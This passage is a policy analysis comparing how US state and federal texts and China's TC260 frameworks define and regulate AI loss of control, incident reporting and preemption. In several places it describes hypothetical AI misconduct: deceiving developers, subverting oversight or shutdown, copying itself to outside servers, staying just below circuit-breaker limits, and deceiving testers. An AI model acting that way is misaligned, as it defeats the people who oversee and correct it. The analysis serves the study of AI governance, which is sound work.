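The wording of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act initially differed from that of California's law but ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version on 19 December 2025. According to CIO Dive's summary at the time, reportable incidents could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior outside of what a user requested", which describes misalignment more than loss of control.

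Hochul had signed the Act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she approved the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the article with a new one. The passages on evading control, loss of control causing death or injury, and deceiving the developer now match California's almost word for word, as does the duty to manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight.

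Shared wording between the two states makes compliance easier for companies, but it also narrowed New York's law. Under the earlier text, autonomous behaviour that no user had requested could have been a reportable incident. Now it is reportable only if it causes injury, involves deception that raises the risk of catastrophe, or meets another part of the definition.

New York's findings are also vaguer than California's. Legislators there mention "catastrophic risks" without examples, so the term "loss of control" appears only in the definition of an incident. The law is stricter in other respects:

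| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The new office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could in principle require reports of incidents that injured nobody. As of early December 2026, the Act has not taken effect.

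### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

On the day that Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
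- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended;
- pursues goals different from those they intended;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms; or
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to ...".

Only the item on subverting oversight or shutdown clearly describes people losing the ability to stop a system, though altering safety constraints could lead to that. The item on unintended goals describes misalignment. The first two cover ordinary errors, such as a chatbot that writes 300 words after a user asked for 200. Only the last item requires harm to humanity, and the "or" means any one item is enough.

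The senators' bill, like the definition of *shikong* proposed by the Chinese lawyer Li Qiang, counts misalignment alone as loss of control. Both definitions include early warning signs, but neither distinguishes minor problems from emergencies. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends that official texts distinguish minor deviations from bounded and strict loss of control, because treating them alike risks both overreaction to small failures and poor preparation for serious ones.

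It separately defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. Attempted scheming counts as an adverse incident even if it fails. That is an advantage over SB 53, under which a failed deception matters only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The bill would require companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over model weights, code and training data on request. A company that did not take part could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. A company that cooperated could still release a model that had schemed throughout the tests. The senators deferred the decision on permanent rules, asking the department to recommend them to Congress within 360 days.

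They also asked for options, "including potential nationalization", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The Action Plan, published two months earlier, does not discuss such a step. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page tracking the bill, lists no action after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

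| Text | Level of wording | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | Implied | Guidance for federal agencies |
| California's SB 53, signed 29 September 2025 | Named | Enforceable duties |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, introduced 29 September 2025 | Defined | None; a bill |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed 19 December 2025 | Named | Law, with enforceable duties from 1 January 2027 |

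### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The only enforceable American duties in this table come from states, and a federal statute could override, or preempt, them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill in November 2025, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), written for the Center for American Progress.

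The White House's Action Plan asked agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, but added that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

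An executive order can start lawsuits and withhold some money, but it cannot repeal a state statute. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, made this argument within days of the order. EPIC campaigns against preemption, but the state laws on frontier AI still stand, which so far supports his argument.

The administration's main target has been Colorado, whose 2024 law dealt with algorithmic discrimination, not loss of control. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. Colorado replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

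Congress, unlike the president, could preempt state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked it for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated the draft Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lawyers at DLA Piper thought the draft could override the state laws on frontier developers.

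In July the two representatives moved part of that draft into a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly cover these areas. It is unclear from that phrase alone whether a law already in force counts as new.

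Preemption would not necessarily weaken the official wording on loss of control. The FRONTIER Act borrows California's definitions but drops the condition of death or injury, so any "loss of control" of a frontier model would be a critical safety incident. A model that ran harmlessly on a rented server for a week would probably count. But the bill's list of what a company's framework must contain has no equivalent of California's clause on models circumventing oversight. Developers might therefore have to report more incidents but explain less about how they plan to prevent them.

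Which state provisions survive therefore depends on the kind of preemption. On 19 November, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. California's clause on circumventing oversight might then stand, while the federal definition of an incident might replace the state's. But someone would have to decide, provision by provision, which text is more protective.

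By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any not passed by 3 January will lapse, and the Democrats will then control the House. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors are already rewriting it to protect stronger state rules. For now, no federal statute overrides SB 53, and the RAISE Act's requirements are due to take effect two days before the new Congress meets.

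## 2025 and 2026: China makes preventing loss of control a governing principle

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and China released its own action plan three days later. Neither plan names loss of control. In September, however, China's TC260 committee added "preventing loss of control" to the principles of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and kept it in a new version a year later. President Xi Jinping used similar words in July 2026. China's binding rules on AI have changed much less and still deal mainly with the content AI systems give users.

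### The Action Plan of July 2025

China presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of the plan's 13 points are about spreading AI, for example through computing infrastructure, shared data and help for developing countries.

The plan's point on safety calls for risk assessments, testing, shared information about threats, and emergency responses. It also supports research to make AI more interpretable and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. The plan lists "controllable" among the qualities AI should have. These measures could help if an AI system escaped its operators' control, though an emergency response system would be just as useful after an ordinary data leak. The plan does not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping control, so its wording rates as "implied".

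At least one speaker at the conference described the danger more clearly than the official text did, as participants had at Bletchley. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April, warned that people could lose control through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, reports the warning in its newsletter *Special Edition*.

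### The new principle in Framework 2.0

TC260 published Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The new version added a fifth principle, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). The four principles in version 1.0 concerned prudence, agile regulation, combining technology with management, and international openness.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said the new principle should keep AI firmly under human control and guard against runaway risks to human survival and development (Jiang, 2025). Jiang's China Daily article, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, also reports a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator. Wang wrote that the framework's core objective had changed from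 preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

The change is smaller than Wang suggests, because China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already asked developers in 2023 to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". But the Initiative did not describe what might go wrong, and version 1.0 described it only in the last of its 26 risk entries. A principle applies to the whole framework. If a bank wanted to let an AI agent move money between accounts, for example, a regulator could cite the principle to ask how staff would stop the agent, even if no risk entry mentioned banking.

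### How the description of the risk changed

Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the committee added a third category, "derivative" risks, to the inherent and application risks of version 1.0. Derivative risks are AI's wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies.

In Jiang's account, the passage on AI escaping control appears among these wider effects. It warns of sudden "leaps" in intelligence. After such a leap, an AI might behave much as version 1.0 describes, creating a risk of its "vying with humanity for control". The leap is new, and it partly explains how an AI could become dangerous before anyone had prepared.

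Moving the entry does not solve the problem with its earlier place in the list. An AI could copy itself to other computers before its developer had sold it to anyone, so this risk is not a side effect of widespread use, as unemployment might be. Wang still saw a benefit in the new category because it brought humanity's long-term survival within the scope of AI safety governance.

Other weaknesses of version 1.0 remain. The entry still includes self-awareness and does not explain why an AI would seek power. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, it does not mention deception, which researchers can already test for. By presenting the danger as a future leap, TC260 gives developers less reason to look for early signs in their current models. The entry also does not describe passive loss of control.

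| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Governing principle | None on loss of control | Fifth of five principles |
| Place in the list of risks | Applications, under ethics | Derivative risks |
| How the danger starts | Not explained | A sudden leap in intelligence |
| Main technical remedy | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers and one-click control |
| Rules for keeping humans in charge | Advice to users in key sectors | An appendix on trustworthy AI, as well as advice by stage of use |

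### How Framework 2.0 grades risks

Version 2.0 is the first to grade risks by severity, on five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Assessors should consider what people use the AI for, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. A hospital's diagnostic system would therefore tend to rank above a game character built on the same model, because mistakes in a hospital can kill people.

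This method suits harms that depend on how people use AI better than it suits loss of control. Even the most capable model in the country could score low on two of the three factors while it is still in a developer's laboratory, because it would have few users and no settled purpose. The method would place such a model at a high level only if assessors gave its intelligence much more weight than its use. The EU's computing threshold partly avoids this problem because it does not depend on how many people use a model.

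*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, calls the grading system relatively high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 left the details to regulators in each sector. Ten days after publishing the framework, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading AI risks. That standard could be more influential than the framework, because it might decide which systems have to meet stricter requirements.

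### Circuit breakers and human authority

The countermeasures are more specific than those in version 1.0. The committee suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker would presumably stop a system automatically when it crossed a set limit, for example if an agent suddenly tried to open thousands of network connections. One-click control would let a person intervene at once. China's framework is more practical on this point than the EU's Code, which does not suggest a tested shutdown mechanism.

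Like the emergency controls in version 1.0, both tools would do little against an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere. A capable system might also learn which behaviour triggers the circuit breaker and stay just below the limit.

An appendix sets out fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. The first, human control, calls for a system at critical stages to ensure that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". But that authority does not always give humans real control. A grid operator who has ten seconds to approve each of an AI's decisions and always presses "yes" has the final say but does not usefully supervise the system. According to Jiang, the appendix also calls for value alignment. China's standard for chatbots treats content that violates "core socialist values" as a safety risk, so "value alignment" could cover a model's outputs as well as its goals.

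Other measures apply at different stages of an AI system's life. According to *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a model, and organisations should check outside tools for weaknesses before deployment and keep logs during operation. Restoring an earlier model would help if retraining had given the newer one an unwanted goal and the company noticed.

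Sheehan and Singer highlight the call for an "AI safety assessment system" and note that methods of measuring AI risks are immature in China, as elsewhere. Without a reliable test for whether a model would evade its operators, a company that is able to shut the model down might not know when to do so.

### Differences between the Chinese and the English

TC260 publishes its frameworks in Chinese and English, and the English is sometimes stronger or less precise. In version 1.0, the official English describes an AI trying to "seize" control from humans, but the Chinese verb, *zhengduo* (争夺), means to contend for something. China Daily's "vying" is closer, and it implies that humans might still keep control.

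TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives the current official English heading of the new principle as "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". The heading has no subject in either language, so it does not specify who might lose control of what. The Chinese version has no word for "ensuring", although the Chinese heading of the first principle does. The word translated as "preventing", *fangfan* (防范), can have that meaning, but "guard against" is often a better translation. An English reader might therefore expect a guarantee where a Chinese reader could see a call for precautions.

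The translators also render the Chinese term for the third category of risks, *yansheng* (衍生), as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. "Secondary" could make an English reader think that TC260 considers these risks less important, but *yansheng* only means that they arise from something else. The translators also use "principles" for two different Chinese words, *yuanze* (原则) for the five governing principles and *zhunze* (准则), which means norms or rules of conduct, for the appendix on trustworthy AI.

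The principle is broader still in general Chinese usage, where, Tsinghua CISS explains, control means commanding something so that it stays within its limits. A censor who keeps a chatbot from discussing a banned subject and an engineer who keeps an agent inside a sealed computer both exercise control in this sense. The heading could refer to either, so the best evidence for what TC260 means is the passage about an AI vying with humanity, which cannot plausibly refer to censorship.

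### Who is speaking

TC260 is a standards committee that works under state direction but does not set policy for the whole Chinese state. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of Framework 2.0 under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer note that the framework's acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei as well as leading laboratories, universities and technical bodies close to the government.

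A CAC announcement that Geopolitechs translated calls Framework 2.0 a "technical document" of the committee, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among voluntary, non-binding initiatives. State media sometimes attribute these documents to a higher authority. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes Framework 3.0 to "the Chinese government", while Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a release notice first posted on the CAC's own social media account, names TC260 as the publisher. Xinhua's attribution is more accurate. The framework is best understood as the view of experts whom the regulator chose and whose work it approved.

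#### Party documents and national law

Senior officials had spoken about control before Framework 2.0, but usually in general terms. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's top seven leaders, said at Davos that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence if the brakes are not under control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that Ding also described unchecked global competition in AI as a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. The comparison with brakes supports safety measures, but Ding was talking about competition between countries, and careless people can cause harm even with AI that works as intended.

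In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* cites the use of this slogan in an essay on national security as a sign of concern about loss of control. That may be right, but the slogan is weak evidence by itself because it is common in Chinese technology policy. The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan list AI, biology, nuclear technology and space among the emerging fields in which China should strengthen its national security capacity. They also call for better AI governance, but do not mention loss of control.

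China's amended Cybersecurity Law, a national statute, took effect on 1 January 2026 with a new clause on AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the clause is mainly a policy signal. It creates no duties for AI developers and does not address specific dangers. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, adds that the clause could provide a basis for later rules. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but the guide reports no official draft of a comprehensive AI law. Academics have proposed drafts, including one with licences for high-risk AI activities.

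Framework 2.0 was therefore more explicit about loss of control than the Party documents and the law above it. An official who wanted to stop the release of an uncontrollable model could cite the framework to explain the danger, but would need a separate legal basis for the order.

#### Binding standards and registration tests

Guidance from TC260 can become binding. Four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and within a year some standards on labelling AI-generated content had come into force. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does with comparable guidance. However, these early standards cover content labelling, so they do not show that TC260 will move as quickly on loss of control.

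Companies must register public chatbots and similar services with the CAC before launch if they could influence public opinion. SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, sets out the requirements such services should meet. It lists 31 risks in training data and generated content, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". It also includes tests of whether a model refuses questions it should not answer.

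A model could pass these tests and still be dangerous in the sense of Framework 2.0. For example, it could refuse every forbidden question but copy itself to an outside server when its developer gave it internet access. Officials may also be unable to fully enforce the stricter measures because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly, according to the introduction to an English translation by CSET.

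TC260 also issues practice guides, which rank below national standards. A draft guide, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), describes the series as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. Concordia AI reports that an earlier guide on AI emergencies tells organisations how to classify and respond to incidents but does not explicitly address risks from the most advanced models. The omission is a missed opportunity, because Framework 2.0 had come out only a week earlier and an escaped model would be an obvious case for an emergency plan.

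The committee's work on AI agents relates more directly to loss of control. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report that identifies 11 threats. Most are practical problems, such as leaked data and unauthorized tool use, but the report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. A spending cap on a purchasing agent would prevent ordinary mistakes and also limit what a misaligned agent could do.

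*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the whole system. Catastrophic risks have entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents, while scholars find that the binding rules share a focus on content safety.

### Official texts of 2026

In June 2026 a more senior official, Premier Li Qiang (a different person from the lawyer who proposed a definition of *shikong*), warned at a meeting in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation. This comes from a machine-written summary, OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), which also mentions job disruption and security threats, so it is weak evidence of exactly what Li meant.

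Xi's wording was clearer in July 2026. At the World AI Conference, he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also recommended laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Politburo had heard almost the same list in April 2025, when the stated aim was AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". In July, Xi also named the danger. MIRI, an American institute that wants international limits on advanced AI, had a reason to look for encouraging statements, but that does not change what Xi said.

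Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. It keeps the principle on loss of control and the appendix on trustworthy AI, and has a separate appendix on managing risks from agents. The preface is more urgent than the earlier warning about a future leap. It says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and raises the question of whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Its word for "control" is *zhangkong* (掌控), which suggests mastery or command, so a search for *shikong* would miss this passage too.

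This is a better account than version 2.0's of how people might lose control. Self-improvement does not require self-awareness, and developers can measure how much of their research AI carries out. Self-improvement could also lead to passive loss of control. If a company's models wrote each new training program and its engineers could no longer check the code, the company might lose control without any model trying to escape.

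Still, in the section on principles, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development its "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*, 第一要务). Preventing loss of control is the last of the five principles. The order may not be a ranking, but the committee clearly wants to make AI safer without stopping its development.

#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In the same week as Xi's speech, countries signed an agreement to establish the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. A Chinese industry bulletin, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), reports the signing and a new AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan from China's economic planning agency. Cooperation on safety governance is one of the plan's eight areas of action, which also include data, computing power, open-source software and training.

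These announcements do not mention loss of control. They suggest an interest in sharing the benefits of AI, as in the Action Plan of July 2025, but news of a signing is not enough to establish what the organisation's founding agreement says about risk. This report therefore does not rate the agreement on the wording scale. Creating a new international body is also not evidence that its members have accepted a duty to keep AI under human control.

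Geopolitechs expected the organisation to represent China and its allies internationally, including at the United Nations, while the CAC kept to its own regulations at home. If that division holds, Chinese diplomats in Shanghai could agree to strong language on loss of control without changing what Chinese developers must do before releasing a model.

| Text | Level of wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
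| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 26 July 2025 | Implied | Political statement |
| Framework 2.0, 15 September 2025 | Named | Guidance |
| AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force 1 January 2026 | Absent | Statute, but no new duties for developers |
| Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | Named | Political statement |
| Framework 3.0, 14 September 2026 | Named | Guidance |

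Neither framework rates as "defined", because both describe dangerous developments but give no test for deciding when people have lost control of a particular system.

### What does China mean by loss of control?

The simplest explanation is that some Chinese officials and experts fear that AI will escape human control. The frameworks describe this happening, and those passages would have no obvious purpose if the only concern were what chatbots say. Zheng, who takes the danger seriously, had also briefed the Politburo. In September 2026, a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk.

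Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but gave it medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. In ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one participant thought that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that leaders had not made up their minds about it. Xi's speech two months later suggests some movement toward making it a priority, though a speech is weak evidence of that.

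Other evidence suggests that the state mostly wants control for itself. Sheehan and Singer write that China's binding AI rules have been driven mainly by concern over politically sensitive content. The registration tests fit this view, as does Wang's commentary, which lists national security and social stability alongside the survival of humanity. The state's interest in control could also distort measures meant to keep AI from escaping human control. An inspector might spend most of an evaluation asking a model about politics and never check whether the model could disable its monitoring software.

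But a government that wants to control its citizens also has good reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. Sheehan and Singer connect the two when they describe the risk that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". The two concerns differ when a person controls the AI but the state does not. If a dissident ran an open model at home and it answered every question faithfully, the Party would have lost control of information, but there would be no loss of control as the EU and the *International AI Safety Report* use the term. China and the EU could both support a rule on shutdown and still disagree about whether it should apply to the dissident's computer.

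The third explanation is diplomacy. The first two frameworks both came with official English translations, and the Chinese authorities say they wrote the first to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. Hong also described version 2.0 as a "China solution" for global governance. In *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (Axios, 2026), one expert said that Beijing had used AI talks with the Biden administration mainly to gather information, and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also considers China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety "low", according to *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* (Hürriyet Daily News).

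These criticisms are more convincing about negotiations than about the frameworks. TC260 released all three versions during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event. The UN General Assembly a week later would have been a better place to release version 2.0 if its main purpose had been to impress foreigners, but China promoted a different initiative there, on spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is primarily for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and the domestic standards it has led to support that conclusion.

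The evidence best fits the view that the Chinese state is really concerned about AI escaping control, but that this concern has not yet changed its main priorities. Diplomacy may help explain why leaders talk about the risk abroad, and the wish to control information explains most of the binding rules. If China required companies to test new models for self-replication or resistance to shutdown before registering them, that would be much stronger evidence of concern than another framework, because the tests would take Chinese companies time and money and would not help with censorship.

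## 2026: New US orders and the Trump-Xi talks

In June, Trump issued two directives on AI and security, which mainly concern hackers, thieves and foreign adversaries. Two months after Xi called on countries to prevent loss of control, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government mentioned loss of control in what it published about these arrangements. In November, according to the US treasury secretary, Trump and Xi also agreed that people should take part in major military decisions, which is a different kind of human control.

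### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its policy clause, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for hardening public and private computer systems "against external threats", protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and developing the country's AI capabilities. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), likewise begins with the cyber defence of military and civilian government systems. An AI that worked against its own operators would not usually count as an external threat. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, calls for companies to guard against their own models as possible insider threats.

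The testing provisions also focus on hacking. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can find out whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

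The benchmarks under Trump's order cover only cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's Executive Order 14110 also covered models that could evade human control through deception. A model that deceived its testers but was mediocre at hacking would therefore have met Biden's definition but would probably fall below Trump's threshold. A model that was very good at hacking would exceed that threshold even if it always stopped when its operators told it to.

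In practice the two dangers overlap. A model would probably have to exploit software weaknesses to escape from a secure server, so a test of hacking skill also measures part of what an escape would require. But such a test doesn't show whether the model would try to escape, which the Seoul statement had covered with the word "propensity".

The order's provision on crime also assumes that a person has misused AI. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, report that the attorney general must prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or uses AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. If an agent broke into a hospital's network during a test without being told to, prosecutors would first have to work out whether any person had committed a crime.

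Companies face no penalty for staying out of the framework. According to Taft, the order says that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by attributing America's lead partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

#### A secret framework and a second directive

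The framework might cover loss of control, but the public cannot check. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met their 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had still not published it in September.

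The government has good reasons to keep some tests secret. If they were public, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But publishing a list of the risks being tested would reveal much less than publishing the tests. Biden's October 2024 memorandum, most of which was public, included such a list, with "system autonomy" on it.

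Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the new one directs national security agencies to form deeper partnerships with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Guarding a model affects who possesses it, not whether its owner can correct it. The White House's summary also calls for "steerable, controllable" systems. This rates as "implied", because an official could want a steerable system only for reliability, without fearing that it might resist correction.

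### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general since September, so despite its name the force could cover ordinary chatbots as well as machines more capable than people.

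Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) describes its purpose as coordinating the government's work so that the United States leads in the technology. Trump also said the force would protect and improve American lives, but did not say what powers it would have, what it would do or who would oversee it.

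Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a security problem, and consulting infrastructure operators suggests concern about cyberattacks. Neither choice shows whether the force will consider AI systems that evade their developers. The force cannot be placed on the wording scale until the administration publishes a mandate.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

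Trump's tone changed during the autumn. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 24 September, shortly before meeting Xi, he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. By early November, Reuters was quoting him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

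These remarks are less contradictory than they sound. Someone could think that AI will never destroy humanity and still want guardrails against fraud or cyberattacks. The September remark is a denial of the most extreme outcome of losing control, and it does not cover smaller cases, such as an agent that shuts down a regional power grid and ignores its operators. The November remark is in favour of guardrails but does not specify the danger they are for. The sequence therefore does not show a government gradually recognising loss of control.

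None of these remarks defines loss of control. A law also stays in force when a politician changes position. California's SB 53 required developers to report a loss of control that injured someone, both when Trump spoke of a hoax and when he later accepted guardrails. The remark about the DOJ describes a real safeguard, but prosecutors mostly act after the damage is done, and they charge people and companies, not AI systems.

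Chinese officials were also dismissive at first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had argued that slowing frontier development would require the United States and China to cooperate, though he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. The Chinese criticism fits poorly with Xi's call in July to forestall loss of control, although it may have been aimed more at Amodei's views on China than at the risk.

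### From Beijing in May to New York in September

The talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue. In the statement, published on gov.cn, Guo called for better governance of AI but did not name any risks.

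According to The Wire China, American media had reported three topics for the Beijing summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. The first comes close to misalignment, but neither government officially confirmed the list.

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave a narrower explanation in public, saying in May that future talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026). He also expected the United States to set the terms. He told CNBC that it would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the work and then take them to the rest of the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

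On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system through which the two countries would alert each other to AI incidents. The meeting had taken about four months to arrange. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the discussion excluded export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. On 24 September China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI.

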